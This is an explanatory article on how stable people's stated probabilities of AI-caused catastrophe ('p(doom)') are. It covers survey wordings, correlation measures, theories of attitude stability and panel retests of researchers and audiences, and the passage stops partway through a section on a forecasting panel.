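# How stable a person's estimate of AI catastrophe is over time and across ways of asking

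## What it means for a person's estimate to be stable

A catastrophe estimate is a person's stated probability that artificial intelligence (AI) will cause human extinction or a comparable disaster. People in the field usually call it p(doom), from the notation P(A) for the probability of an event A. Tim Tyler, a programmer, seems to have been the first to write the term, in a May 2009 comment on LessWrong, a web forum about reasoning and AI risk. For years, only that forum's readers and some AI researchers used it. The press began using it in 2023, after OpenAI released its model GPT-4 and two of the best-known scientists in the field, Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, began to warn about AI's dangers.

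People's stated probabilities of AI catastrophe range from below 0.01% (Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta) to 99.9% and above (Roman Yampolskiy, a computer scientist who writes on AI safety). These estimates differ by a factor of about ten thousand even though both men can read the same papers, so such a figure may reflect the person as well as the evidence. Checking whether people give the same figure when asked again can help test this, but "the same figure" has to be defined first, because an estimate can be stable in one sense and not in another.

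### What the figure is a probability of

"Doom" has no agreed meaning. In *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) asked AI researchers for the probability that future AI advances will cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". Permanent disempowerment could leave billions of people alive. Some respondents saw that question with no time limit, some with a limit of 100 years, and others saw a version about humans failing to control advanced AI. In AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey, the survey's leader, Katja Grace, concedes that the answers do not show how much of the probability is for literal extinction, and she thinks the share may be low.

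In Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers*, Nate Soares, president of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, describes literal extinction, with everyone on the planet dying. The Forecasting Research Institute collects predictions from experts and practised forecasters. In spring 2026 it asked instead about an AI-caused catastrophe that kills at least 10% of the world's population, according to Insider.gr's *Bloomberg*, a Greek account of a Bloomberg article.

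The MIT AI Risk Initiative set a much lower threshold, according to NDTV's *Will AI End Humanity?* It defined "catastrophic harm" as at least a million deaths or $100 billion in losses within five years, and more than 270 experts put the chance of that at 10% if nobody adds safeguards. Portfolio's *Nem csak a techcégek lázadói félnek* (2026) reports that the median answer in the latest round of Grace's survey was also 10%, but for extinction or permanent disempowerment. An estimate of 10% can therefore refer to a million deaths or to human extinction.

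Personal estimates also differ in their deadlines and conditions, so we can't rank people by pessimism from the percentages alone. *Will AI kill us all---or just make mathematicians obsolete?* (2026) gives three examples in a note. Evan Hubinger, head of alignment at the AI company Anthropic, gave more than 10% for extinction within the next decade. Geoffrey Irving, formerly of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, gave about 50% with no time limit. Marcus Williams of OpenAI reportedly gave 70% within three years, assuming no regulation or coordinated slowdown comes first.

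A person can hold several different estimates of AI catastrophe at once without contradiction. In April 2023 the AI researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of human extinction from building powerful AI at about 20%, and the chance that humanity will have irreversibly messed up its future within ten years of building it at about 50%. An interviewer who heard "20%" one month and "50%" the next might report that he had changed his mind dramatically when he hadn't. Any test of stability over time therefore has to keep the event, the deadline and the conditions fixed.

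### Four questions about stability

When a group of people answers a question twice in the same wording, their estimates can be stable in three ways. The group average can stay the same; psychologists call a shift in it a mean-level change. People can keep their positions relative to one another, whatever happens to the average, which is called rank-order stability. Each person can also give the same number both times. A fourth kind of stability is whether a person gives the same number when the elicitation format changes. The format includes the wording, response scale, time limit, conditions and examples that come with a question.

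Suppose five people, A to E, give catastrophe estimates of 1, 3, 5, 20 and 50%. The table shows four ways a second round might go. All the figures are invented.

| | First answer | Everyone's odds double | Answers shuffled | A, B and C trade answers | Only E changes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1% | 2.0% | 50% | 5% | 1% |
| B | 3% | 5.8% | 1% | 1% | 3% |
| C | 5% | 9.5% | 3% | 3% | 5% |
| D | 20% | 33.3% | 5% | 20% | 20% |
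| E | 50% | 66.7% | 20% | 50% | 5% |
| Median | 5% | 9.5% | 5% | 5% | 5% |
| Mean | 15.8% | 23.5% | 15.8% | 15.8% | 6.8% |
| Correlation with first answer, raw percentages | | 0.995 | −0.05 | 0.99 | 0.24 |
| Same, log-odds | | 1.00 | −0.04 | 0.84 | 0.69 |
| Same, ranks only | | 1.00 | 0.00 | 0.70 | 0.82 |

Odds are the probability that something happens divided by the probability that it doesn't, so 20% is odds of 1 to 4, and doubling them to 2 to 4 gives 33.3%. When everyone's odds double, every estimate changes and the median nearly doubles, but the order from A to E stays the same. A newspaper would report that alarm is rising, even though someone studying what distinguishes A from E would find no change.

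In the shuffled round, by contrast, A goes from least worried to most worried, and the old answers don't predict the new ones. But the group still gives the same five numbers, so the median, mean and spread don't change, and a pollster who saw only those figures would call the group perfectly stable.

If each person's estimate stays the same, so do the average and the ranking. But the average and the ranking can both stay the same while optimists' estimates fall and pessimists' estimates rise. The table also applies to different ways of asking if each later column is read as the answers to a second version of the question, asked five minutes after the first. A new wording might double everybody's odds, which would matter a great deal to anyone quoting the estimates but very little to anyone comparing people.

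### Correlations, and the scale to compute them on

The usual measure of rank-order stability is the test-retest correlation, the correlation between the answers the same people give to the same question on two occasions. Write x for a person's first answer and y for the second, with x̄ and ȳ for the group averages. Then

r = Σ(x − x̄)(y − ȳ) / √[Σ(x − x̄)² · Σ(y − ȳ)²]

where Σ means adding up over all the people. The result is 1 when the second answers are an exact rising straight-line function of the first, and 0 when there is no linear relation between them. Because the formula uses only distances from the average, adding the same amount to everybody's second answer leaves r untouched. A high test-retest correlation is thus compatible with everyone having changed their number. To see whether own numbers hold, one has to look at the size of the changes themselves.

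A correlation calculated on raw percentages depends heavily on the few people who give very high estimates, because most people give low ones and the formula multiplies and squares distances from the average. In the example, E's answer is 34 points above the mean and accounts for 69% of the total squared distance. As the last two columns of the table show, the raw correlation is still 0.99 when A, B and C trade answers, although this changes three of the five estimates, one of them fivefold. It drops to 0.24 when only E changes and the other four people repeat their answers exactly.

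Real samples have the same lopsided shape. On the undated extinction question, Grace and colleagues report a median of 5%, a mean of 16.2% and a standard deviation (the typical distance from the mean) of 23 points. An answer of 90% is 74 points above that mean, and an answer of 0% is 16 points below it. Squaring these distances gives the 90% answer about twenty times the weight of the 0% answer. A raw correlation from such a sample would mostly reflect whether a minority of very worried people stayed very worried.

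The common remedy is to convert each probability p to its log-odds, ln(p/(1 − p)). On this scale, going from 1% to 2% is a move of 0.70, compared with 0.04 for going from 50% to 51%. Doubling the odds adds 0.69 whatever the starting probability, which is why the "odds double" column has a log-odds correlation of exactly 1. The log-odds correlation is 0.84 in the column where the three low answers change places, so the reordering is at least visible.

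Log-odds have their own weakness at the bottom of the scale. In AI Impacts' *FAQ*, Grace suspects that many of the 0% and 1% answers in her survey would be better represented by tiny fractions of a percent, and points out that this makes no difference to the median. It could make a large difference to a log-odds correlation, because the distance from 1% down to 0.01% is about the same as the distance from 1% up to 50%. And 0% has no log-odds, so an analyst has to replace it with some small number, and the choice can largely determine the result. A correlation on ranks avoids both problems, but it treats the gap between 3% and 5% like the gap between 20% and 50%. It seems sensible to want all three correlations.

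Even on the right scale, answers wobble. Someone whose view is "unlikely, but I wouldn't rule it out" might say 5% on Monday and 10% on Thursday. Measurement error is variation of this kind, which reflects no change in what the person believes. If beliefs stay put and the errors on the two occasions are unrelated, the expected correlation is

r = V(belief) / (V(belief) + V(error))

where V is the variance, the square of the standard deviation. Take beliefs as spread out as the five first answers in the table, with a standard deviation of 1.6 in log-odds, and let answers miss them by a typical 0.75, which is the distance from 5% to 10%. The expected correlation is then about 0.82, though nobody has changed their mind. Now take a more uniform group, with beliefs mostly between 3% and 8%. The same wobble yields about 0.31. A low correlation may thus mean that people are fickle, or only that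 they agreed with each other to begin with. Two answers per person cannot separate error from a real change of mind.

### Why a run of surveys does not settle it

All of these measures require matching each person's second answer to their first. A matched panel survey allows this because it puts the question to the same identified people again. A repeated cross-section survey draws a new sample each time, so it can track the group average but can't provide any of these measures.

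Grace's organisation, AI Impacts, surveyed AI researchers in 2016, 2022, 2023 and 2024 with nearly identical questions. The series is a repeated cross-section, though people often treat it as a record of how researchers' minds have changed. For 2022, AI Impacts invited a random half of the researchers who had published at two large conferences in 2021. For 2023, it invited everyone it could reach who had published at any of six venues in 2022. On the undated extinction question, the median was 5% both times, from 149 people and then from 1,321, and the mean went from 15.7% to 16.2%. Grace and colleagues call the results very similar, and for the field as a whole they are. But the shuffled column of the table would look just as similar. Some researchers presumably answered in both years, but the averages pool them with everybody else, so they don't show whether any individual's estimate changed.

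A change in the median is no more informative about individuals. For the 2024 round, AI Impacts invited people who had published in 2023, and the median on the same question rose to 10%, according to Portfolio. Many researchers may have doubled their estimates, the newer authors may have been more worried than the older ones, or the 10% of invited people who replied may have differed from the 15% who had replied the year before. Across the three extinction wordings, just over half of the 2024 respondents (51%) gave 10% or more. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, a fairly small movement from 5% to 10% could have shifted the median from one popular answer to the next. The mean rose by about two points.

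Even the group average can be stable on one question and change on another. Besides one of the extinction wordings, the 2022 and 2023 surveys included a question on how good or bad the long-run effects of human-level AI would be, with "extremely bad (e.g. human extinction)" as one of the outcomes. Between the two surveys, the mean probability of that outcome fell from 14% to 9%, while the mean on the undated extinction question barely changed.

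The survey comes closer to showing whether a person's estimate is stable across question formats. AI Impacts randomly assigns each person one of three extinction wordings. Comparing the answers is useful because wording can shift them strongly, but it compares groups rather than one person's answers. Each respondent who finishes also answers the question about extremely bad outcomes, and so gives two related estimates in one sitting. Matching those pairs would show whether people who give a high probability on one question also give a high probability on the other. In the main text, Grace and colleagues instead compare the shares of respondents who gave at least a 10% chance, which were 38% for extremely bad outcomes and 41% to 51% for the extinction wordings.

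Interviews can show what a well-known person said in different years, but interviewers rarely repeat the question word for word.

### Trait, state and temperament

Discussions of where such estimates come from often use the terms trait, state and temperament, from personality psychology. A trait is a characteristic that a person shows across many situations and over years. A state is a passing condition, such as today's mood or the fright after a bad piece of news. The same emotion can be either a trait or a state. Questionnaires measure trait anxiety by how a person generally feels and state anxiety by how the person feels right now, and someone low in trait anxiety can still be highly anxious for an afternoon. Temperament is the set of a person's lasting emotional tendencies, including trait anxiety, so it belongs with the traits. It covers how readily someone generally feels fear or cheer,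 but not their opinions about AI.

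## Three accounts of what a personal estimate reflects

Survey researchers have debated for about sixty years why a person answers the same question differently on two occasions. Their questions were about abortion, government spending and foreign politics rather than AI, but their explanations also apply to catastrophe estimates. The first is that a person has a settled disposition to answer in a certain way and gradually returns to it after any disturbance. The second is that the estimate is a belief, which changes only when evidence arrives. The third is that most people have no estimate until someone asks for one, and then put one together from whatever comes to mind.

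### A settled disposition

In 1972, over 40% of American adults supported a law against interracial marriage. Thirty years later that opinion was so rare that the long-running General Social Survey dropped the question. Either many people changed their minds, or older people died and younger people with other views took their place. The sociologists Stephen Vaisey and Omar Lizardo examined a range of the survey's questions in 2016 and concluded that replacement was probably the main cause of changes in opinion. If they are right, adults mostly keep the views they formed early in life.

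Kiley and Vaisey (2020), in *Measuring Stability and Change in Personal Culture Using Panel Data*, turned this idea into a test on individuals. They write down two models of how a person arrives at an answer y on occasion t:

settled dispositions: y(t) = U + v(t)

active updating: y(t) = y(t − 1) + v(t)

U is the person's fixed baseline, and v(t) is whatever is particular to occasion t, such as that week's news. In the settled model, v(t) affects only one answer, but in the updating model it also affects later answers, because each answer starts from the one before.

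Suppose someone gives a catastrophe estimate of 5% one year and 20% the next. Both models allow for that, so two answers can't tell them apart. They differ about the third. If the person has updated, the best guess is 20% again. If the person is varying around a baseline, the best guess is midway between the two answers, which is about 10% on the log-odds scale. Kiley and Vaisey therefore use panels with three rounds and estimate

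E(y₃) = α + φβy₂ + (1 − φ)βy₁

where E(y₃) is the expected third answer and α is a constant. The weight φ (phi) divides the predictive power between the two earlier answers. At 0.5, the older answer is as good a guide as the newer one, which fits a fixed baseline. Near 1, the older answer adds nothing, so the changes between the first two rounds have lasted. β (beta) measures consistency, meaning how well the earlier answers predict the third at all. It is 0 if people answer at random.

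The same contrast appears in test-retest correlations. In the earlier example, where answers vary around fixed beliefs, the expected correlation was 0.82 after either one year or two. If the same group instead answered without error, but each person's belief changed by a typical 1.1 in log-odds every year, the correlation would again be 0.82 after one year but would fall to 0.72 after two. A single correlation, however precise, therefore can't show whether answers are varying around fixed beliefs or the beliefs themselves are changing.

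Kiley and Vaisey applied the test to 183 questions that the General Social Survey asked the same adults three times over four years, in panels run between 2006 and 2014. They found no evidence of lasting change on 75 of the questions, about 40%, and most values of φ fell between 0.5 and 0.6. One of the higher values, 0.62, was for a question on whether a woman pregnant from rape should be able to get a legal abortion. Of the 2,259 people who answered it three times, 257 switched between the first and second rounds. If all those switches had been temporary, about 129 people would have repeated their new answer in the third round, but 147 did. That leaves about 18 people, less than 1% of the sample, who seem to have changed their minds for good.

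A second method favoured the settled model more clearly. Vaisey and Kiley (2021), in *A Model-Based Method for Detecting Persistent Cultural Change Using Panel Data*, fitted both kinds of model to all three answers at once, for 536 combinations of question and panel. The settled model did better in 71% of them and the updating model in 16%, with neither clearly better in the rest. Only three questions favoured updating in every panel: newspaper reading, going to bars and having a gun at home. Gun ownership is a useful check on the method because a gun stays in the house until somebody gets rid of it, so the method should detect lasting change there.

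A "settled" estimate in this sense can still change temporarily. Someone who says 5%, then 20%, then 5% fits the model well, as long as the move to 20% has no lasting effect.

It's less clear that a question about AI would behave like a question about abortion. Confidence in the executive branch of the US government had the highest φ of all 183 questions because of the one panel in which the president changed between the first two rounds (φ = 0.95). In the panel that fell entirely under President Obama, φ was 0.57. Kiley and Vaisey attribute this to the wording staying the same while the thing it referred to changed. "AI" also referred to something different in 2026 than in 2022. Kiley and Vaisey found lasting change on gay rights too, an issue that was receiving enormous public attention while political leaders were switching sides.

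A few questions even showed more updating among older people, including whether ageing parents should live with their children. Kiley and Vaisey suggest that people may not form clear opinions on such things until they have to consider them. Few adults had to consider extinction by AI before 2023, so hardly anyone can have brought a settled opinion about it from childhood. For the settled account to work here, the baseline has to be something more general, such as trust in technology or a habit of expecting things to go wrong, which people then apply to AI. (Whether that something is emotional, and so part of temperament, is a further step.)

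The method also misses shifts that move everybody by the same amount, because these go into the constant α. If the release of GPT-4 had permanently doubled everyone's estimated odds of catastrophe, φ would not have reflected it. Measurement error also pulls φ towards 0.5, because an error that a person doesn't repeat looks the same as a return to baseline.

Other sociologists object that four years is too short. *Change in personal culture over the life course* (2023) points to growing evidence from longer panels that attitudes change after major life transitions. *Quantifying the Importance of Change for Understanding Differences in Personal Culture* fairly objects that comparing two models shows whether people change but not how much. A few people making large, lasting changes could affect the spread of opinion more than many people making small, temporary ones.

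### A belief that follows evidence

People who state a catastrophe estimate usually present it as a conclusion about the world and give reasons for it. Many of them also learned an explicit theory of how such a conclusion should change with evidence. The site Read the Sequences collects the essays that Eliezer Yudkowsky used to teach LessWrong's early readers to reason about evidence. When an observation counts against a belief, he tells them, "Just shift downward a little, and wait for more evidence." If the belief is true, supporting evidence should soon push the probability up again.

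The theory behind this is Bayes' rule, which is simplest in log-odds:

new log-odds = old log-odds + ln[P(evidence if catastrophe is coming) / P(evidence if it isn't)]

If a laboratory publishes a result that is twice as probable in a world heading for catastrophe as in one that isn't, everyone who interprets it that way doubles their odds of catastrophe, and their ranking stays the same. Rank-order stability can therefore be perfect among people who update correctly on the evidence. Their lasting differences come from their starting estimates or from evidence that only some of them have seen.

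A coherent forecaster also can't expect their estimate to rise or fall on average. Someone who expects to say 20% next month already has reason to say 20% today. The formal test for excess movement in forecasts builds on this idea. An estimate can still rationally fall over time if the question has a deadline. Suppose someone gives a 10% chance of a catastrophe within ten years and thinks it equally likely in each year if it hasn't happened yet. After five years without a catastrophe, and with nothing else learned, they should say about 5%. The small chance that a catastrophe happens and the estimate jumps to 100% balances the likely gradual fall. A researcher who repeats "10% by 2035" every year until 2034 has become much more pessimistic, even though the number hasn't changed.

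The best evidence on how people revise forecasts comes from the Good Judgment Project, a research team that won a forecasting tournament run for the US intelligence agencies between 2011 and 2015. Volunteers gave probabilities for events in world politics and could revise them at any time. Atanasov, Witkowski and colleagues (2020), in *Small steps to accuracy*, studied 515 of these forecasters on 481 questions and measured their accuracy with the Brier score. For a yes-or-no question, the score is 2(1 − f)², where f is the probability the forecaster gave to what happened, so 0 is perfect and 2 is the worst possible.

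The average forecaster made about two forecasts per question and changed the forecast by 20 percentage points at each revision. Forecasters who made smaller revisions were more accurate, as were those who revised more often. A forecaster with average habits would score an estimated 0.36. That score would improve to 0.33 if the typical revision were 10 points, and worsen to 0.39 if it were 31 points. Superforecasters, whom the project then placed in teams, made about five forecasts per question and changed them by 11 points at a time.

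Atanasov and colleagues found that small revisions went with accuracy mainly because the forecasters who made them had started closer to the right answer and had less to correct. They tested whether caution itself helped by recalculating each person's forecasts as if every revision had been up to 30% smaller or larger. Shrinking the revisions made final forecasts worse, by up to 4%, while enlarging them by 20 to 30% helped very slightly. Frequent revisers did not start with the same advantage, but they became more accurate as they went along.

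The average person re-entered their previous number in about a fifth of their forecasts, and the people who did this most were slightly less accurate. The average person also attempted 113 questions but revised an answer on only 43. An unchanged estimate may mean that nothing relevant happened, or that the person never reconsidered it.

How a person revises their forecasts seems to be a characteristic of that person. Atanasov and colleagues split each forecaster's questions at random into two sets. The correlation between the sets was 0.98 for how often people revised and 0.79 for how far they moved, compared with 0.75 for accuracy. Both sets came from the same tournament, so these figures don't show that the habits last for years. They do suggest that, given the same news, one person could consistently make small revisions and another large ones, whatever the topic. But the habits can change.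 An hour of training, given to randomly chosen forecasters, made their revisions about 12% smaller on average and their forecasts more accurate.

This finding may not carry over to AI catastrophe. The tournament's questions were open for a median of 81 days, after which forecasters learned the answer, their score and their rank. People estimating the chance of human extinction get no such feedback. Atanasov and colleagues also note that most of their forecasters were American and most of the questions were about other countries, which probably kept political passions low. A person who works on AI safety, or who has publicly dismissed the risk as nonsense, has more at stake. The tournament does show that some people, given feedback and a reason to care, can keep adjusting their probability estimates.

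### An answer constructed when asked

The third account comes from political scientists who doubted that most survey answers report an opinion at all. Its classic text is Converse's *The nature of belief systems in mass publics* (1964), which argued, according to a summary by the University of Michigan's Institute for Social Research, that the voting public does not hold consistent opinions across issues or over time. Political scientists came to call an answer with no real opinion behind it a non-attitude. Respondents give such an answer out of politeness because the interviewer wants one, and they may answer differently next time because they have no opinion to report.

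*A Simple Theory of the Survey Response* (Zaller and Feldman, 1992) gives a less dismissive account than Converse's. Opinion researchers had long been troubled that people's answers varied a great deal over time and that seemingly trivial changes to a questionnaire altered them. They usually treated both as error. Zaller and Feldman explain both by dropping the assumption that most people have opinions as specific as the questions on a typical survey. They propose that most people have conflicting ideas about most political issues and answer from whichever ideas are "at the top of their heads" at that moment. On this view, respondents have plenty of ideas about an issue, rather than too few, as Converse thought.

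A hypothetical example shows how one mechanism can make a person's answers vary both over time and with the wording of the question. A person has picked up ten ideas about AI, four alarming and six reassuring. When asked about the risk, they recall three of the ten at random and answer according to the majority, so they give an alarming answer one time in three. If they are asked on two separate occasions, their answers will conflict 44% of the time, even if they have learned and forgotten nothing in between. If the question mentions one of the alarming ideas, so that it is certain to be among the three, they will give an alarming answer 58% of the time.

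However, the ten ideas themselves can stay the same for a long time. Someone with nine alarming ideas and one reassuring one will be alarmed every time, whichever three come to mind. So an answer made up on the spot can still be very stable if the person's ideas mostly support the same conclusion. We should expect the least stable answers from people who find both sides persuasive.

Feelings can also affect an estimate. The psychologists Norbert Schwarz and Gerald Clore proposed that people often use their current mood as information about whatever they are judging. A person who is gloomy for an unrelated reason may take the gloom as a sign that AI will go badly, and give a higher estimate than they would have the day before.

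Catastrophe estimates seem to fit this account well, because few survey questions ask for such a specific answer. A person may have real hopes and fears about AI but nothing in mind that corresponds to 12% rather than 4%. Still, the evidence for construction from other topics is mixed. Kiley and Vaisey found almost no consistency in answers to questions about racial stereotypes, and low consistency on particular items of government spending. People were much more consistent on abortion and the legalisation of marijuana, which is hard to explain if they were making up answers each time.

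Zaller later conceded that the theory of public opinion he went on to develop overlooks some attitudes that are harder to shape. It leaves out, among others, Converse's "issue publics", small groups who care a great deal about one issue. AI safety researchers are surely one of these groups. An engineer who first encounters the extinction question in a survey is much more likely to construct an answer on the spot than someone who has defended the same estimate on podcasts for three years.

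The three-round test does little to identify constructed answers. If people make up a fresh answer every time, their deviations are random and don't carry over to later answers, so the first and second answers predict the third equally well. That gives a φ of 0.5, just as a firm disposition would. Kiley and Vaisey acknowledge this and count theories of construction as compatible with their settled model. The difference has to show up in β, which should be high for firm dispositions and low for invented answers. But β, like any correlation, will also be low in a group whose members all hold similar views.

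### What each account predicts

The table compares the three accounts in their pure forms. It assumes that the event, the deadline and the conditions stay the same, and that people answer sincerely. Some respondents may instead pick a number to show which side they are on, or to annoy the researchers. The last column shows where two accounts predict the same result.

| | Settled disposition | Belief that follows evidence | Answer constructed when asked | Same prediction |
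|---|---|---|---|---|
| Test-retest correlation after a quiet week | High | High | Low, except among people whose ideas mostly point one way | Disposition and evidence |
| Test-retest correlation after a year | About the same as after a week | Lower than after a week if people met different evidence; still high if they all met the same | About the same as after a week, so still low | Disposition and construction: no further drop with time |
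| Response to news | A temporary move, then a return to baseline | A lasting move if the news is informative; otherwise none | A move while the news is on people's minds, then a fade | Disposition and construction |
| Response to argument | Little or no lasting change | A lasting move if the argument is new to the person and sound; none if it is familiar | A move while the argument is fresh, then a fade | Disposition and construction |
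| Sensitivity to format | Numbers may shift, but people keep their order | None between wordings that mean the same | Large, and different for different people | Disposition and evidence: people keep their order |

No single row of the table cleanly separates all three accounts. Asking people again after a week, or in another format, can reveal that they construct their estimates when asked, but it can't distinguish a disposition from a well-kept belief. Following people for months after a piece of news can show whether their estimates changed permanently, but if the estimates drift back, the cause could be either a personal baseline or a fading memory of the headlines. To tell the three accounts apart, a study would need both kinds of repetition with the same people.

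Memory makes the top row harder to interpret. Someone who remembers saying 10% last Tuesday can repeat it, whether or not a belief or a disposition lies behind it. Survey researchers have a similar worry that people in long panels stick to their earlier answers to seem consistent. Kiley and Vaisey thought this couldn't explain their results, because their respondents contradicted themselves too often. The problem is more serious for catastrophe estimates, since a p(doom) is a single memorable number that friends and journalists ask about repeatedly.

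The accounts can also all be true at once. In log-odds, a person's answer might be the sum of a lasting baseline, the effect of the evidence they have absorbed so far, and chance influences on the day they are asked. The relative size of these parts could differ from person to person, and could change as someone who once guessed starts to read about the subject. Vaisey and Kiley admit that even when the data on a question favour the updating model, neither of their methods can be used to determine what share of people are making the lasting changes.

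## Whether the same people give the same answer when surveyed again

Nobody seems to have published a test-retest correlation for an AI catastrophe estimate. AI Impacts has asked researchers about extinction in several years, but Grace and colleagues compare the 2022 and 2023 answers only as group results, rather than matching each person's answers. The survey behind the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* asked a standing panel about an AI catastrophe that kills more than 10% of the world's population, but it did not do so until 2026, so there has been little time to repeat the question.

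One study did put the extinction question to the same people twice, on a single evening and with a talk about the danger in between. Two longer panels asked people about AI again after nine months and after about three years, though their questions were about when powerful AI will arrive and how much it will matter. (Forecasting tournaments also record people's estimates more than once. Participants argue with each other in between, so tournaments are better evidence about persuasion.)

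### An hour apart at Harvard

In March 2026, about 180 people came to Harvard to hear Nate Soares talk about *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the book he wrote with Eliezer Yudkowsky. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) reports how the audience answered the same questions before and after the event. Soares spoke for about 13 minutes. Greg Kestin, who teaches physics at Harvard, then questioned him and raised counterarguments for about 35 minutes, and the audience had another 13 minutes.

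The main question, taken from Grace's survey, was about extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment, with no time limit. People were told to assume that AI companies proceed largely unimpeded. They chose one of seven bands instead of typing a number: under 5%, 5–20%, 20–40%, 40–60%, 60–80%, 80–95% or above 95%. Kestin and Soares could match 89 people across the two surveys. Of these, 54 (61%) chose the same band both times, 29 chose a higher one and 6 a lower one. The median rose from the 40–60% band to the 60–80% band.

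It's hard to say whether 61% understates or overstates how stable these people's estimates normally are. The talk gave them a reason to change, and some may have felt pressure to agree with the speaker, even though the poll was anonymous. But they could also remember the band they had chosen an hour earlier, which could make their estimates look more stable. Psychologists usually wait longer to limit the effect of memory. *Understanding Critical Thinking in Generative Artificial Intelligence Use* (2025), which introduces a questionnaire on how critically people use AI tools, describes retests of 92 people after one week and 122 after two, intervals chosen for the same reason.

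The bands also hide some changes and exaggerate others. A person who went from 41% to 59% counts as unchanged, and one who went from 59% to 61% counts as having moved up.

Stability differed a great deal with how much people said they had already heard about the subject:

| Prior familiarity | People | Same band | Higher | Lower | Average change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A little | 15 | 40% | 60% | 0% | +12 points |
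| Moderate | 31 | 52% | 39% | 10% | +10 points |
| A great deal | 32 | 75% | 22% | 3% | +3 points |
| Expert | 10 | 80% | 0% | 20% | −4 points |

Before the talk, familiarity had no significant correlation with people's estimates. Afterwards, people who had been less familiar tended to give higher estimates (a rank correlation of −0.25). So the talk changed how people's estimates ranked against each other as well as the average.

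A talk should move newcomers most whether people make up their estimates when asked or update real beliefs on evidence. Kestin and Soares think people really updated their beliefs, partly because those whose estimates rose also tended to become more confident. But a persuasive talk could also make people more confident in a made-up answer. A third poll a month later would have helped, since the change should have faded by then if the answers were made up.

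The audience's median estimate was also unusually high before the talk, at about 50%, compared with the 5% that AI researchers gave in 2023. Soares gave the talk and was an author of the paper.

### Three years apart: AI researchers in 2016 and 2019

In 2019, Zhang, Dreksler and colleagues recontacted all 352 respondents to AI Impacts' 2016 survey for *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). They got 84 replies and could match 49 people's answers from both years on the main question. It asked when "high-level machine intelligence" will exist, meaning machines that can do every task better and more cheaply than human workers. The answers don't show how likely people think a catastrophe is, since someone can expect such machines by 2040 and still think them safe.

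Depending on the version of the question, each person estimated either the probability of such machines within 10, 20 and 40 years or the number of years until that probability reached 10%, 50% and 90%. Zhang and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers, combined the curves, and found the year in which the combined curve passed 50%. For the 49 matched people, that year changed from 2062 to 2076.

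The shift was not statistically significant. On the two main tests, chance alone would produce a shift at least this large about one time in ten. Zhang and colleagues describe the results as pointing to stability in the recontacted researchers' forecasts.

That conclusion is about the group as a whole. With 49 people, a real 14-year shift could easily fail to reach significance, and Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that the panel's size makes such changes difficult to test. More importantly, these tests measure movement in a common direction, so they would show very little if half the researchers had moved their dates later and the other half earlier.

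The answers behind the combined curve show that some individuals did change enormously:

| | Median 2016 | Median 2019 | Mean 2016 | Mean 2019 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Probability within a given time (22 people)** | | | | |
| 10 years | 2% | 1% | 9% | 5% |
| 20 years | 10% | 4% | 21% | 11% |
| 40 years | 22% | 10% | 42% | 25% |
| **Years until a given probability (27 people)** | | | | |
| 10% | 17 | 20 | 75 | 42 |
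| 50% | 47 | 40 | 453 | 125 |
| 90% | 97 | 100 | 11,315 | 625 |

In the last row, the median moved by three years. The mean fell by more than 10,600 years, so at least one person must have made their date earlier by at least that much. The test for a common shift among these 27 people still found almost no evidence of one (p = 0.86), because most people's answers didn't move together in either direction.

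The 22 people who gave probabilities did shift as a group (p = 0.03). Their median probability for 40 years ahead fell by more than half, even though that date had moved from 2056 to 2059, which should have raised it slightly. The time between surveys also affects how to read answers given in years. Someone who still expects the machines in 2060 should say 44 years in 2016 and 41 in 2019, so a person who says 44 both times has moved their date from 2060 to 2063.

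The survey's question about long-run impact is closer to a question about catastrophe. Respondents divided 100% probability among five outcomes, from "extremely good" to "extremely bad (e.g., human extinction)". Zhang and colleagues scored the outcomes from 2 down to −2 and calculated each person's expected score. For the 68 people who answered in both years, the average was 0.478 in 2016 and only 0.006 lower in 2019.

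The tables don't give a correlation between people's two scores, but their standard errors allow a rough estimate. A standard error is the standard deviation divided by the square root of the number of people. If the scores were equally spread out in both years, then

r = 1 − ½ × (standard error of the change / standard error of the 2016 average)²

which gives 1 − ½ × (0.092 / 0.086)², or about 0.43. If the 2019 scores were a fifth less spread out than the 2016 ones, the correlation would be about 0.3, and if they were a fifth more spread out, about 0.54. The same standard errors imply that individual scores changed by a typical 0.75 points, slightly more than the typical distance between a person and the group average in 2016. Nearly all of that movement cancelled out in the mean.

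A correlation of 0.43 over three years would mean that the researchers' ranking relative to one another held to some extent but also changed a good deal. Two survey rounds aren't enough to tell whether they changed their minds or just answered imprecisely. The score also isn't an estimate of catastrophe, because someone who puts 100% on "more or less neutral" scores 0, and so does someone who splits their probability evenly between "extremely good" and "extremely bad". A researcher could move from the first view to the second, and from a catastrophe estimate of 0% to one of 50%, without any change in their score.

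For the "extremely bad" outcome alone, Zhang and colleagues compare the medians of all respondents, which were 5% in 2016 and 2% in 2019, but don't report the matched answers. The 68 people gave a probability for that outcome in both years when asked nearly the same question, so their answers could be used to calculate the missing test-retest correlation for something close to a catastrophe estimate.

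The 2016–2019 retest took place before ChatGPT, and later surveys suggest that forecasts have moved faster since. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) reports that the median date for high-level machine intelligence came 13 years closer between two surveys a year apart. Those surveys drew new samples, but the earlier retest may still overstate how stable people's answers would be now.

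### Nine months apart: the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel

*The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025) describes LEAP, a larger and more recent panel that does follow individuals. Each month, the Forecasting Research Institute asks AI experts, superforecasters and members of the public for numerical predictions. The panel has 60 superforecasters and more than 300 experts, including computer scientists, economists, AI company staff and policy researchers.

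In its first wave, in summer 2025, and again in its eighth, in April and May 2026, LEAP asked panellists how large AI's impact on society will be by 2040. They answered on the Technological Richter Scale, which the forecaster Nate Silver devised to rank technologies by impact. Level 7 is a technology of the decade, such as credit cards; level 8, of the century, such as electricity; level 9, of the millennium, such as agriculture; and level 10, of the epoch, comparable to the rise of humans. Each panellist spread their probability over the levels, and the average level weighted by those probabilities is their expected level.

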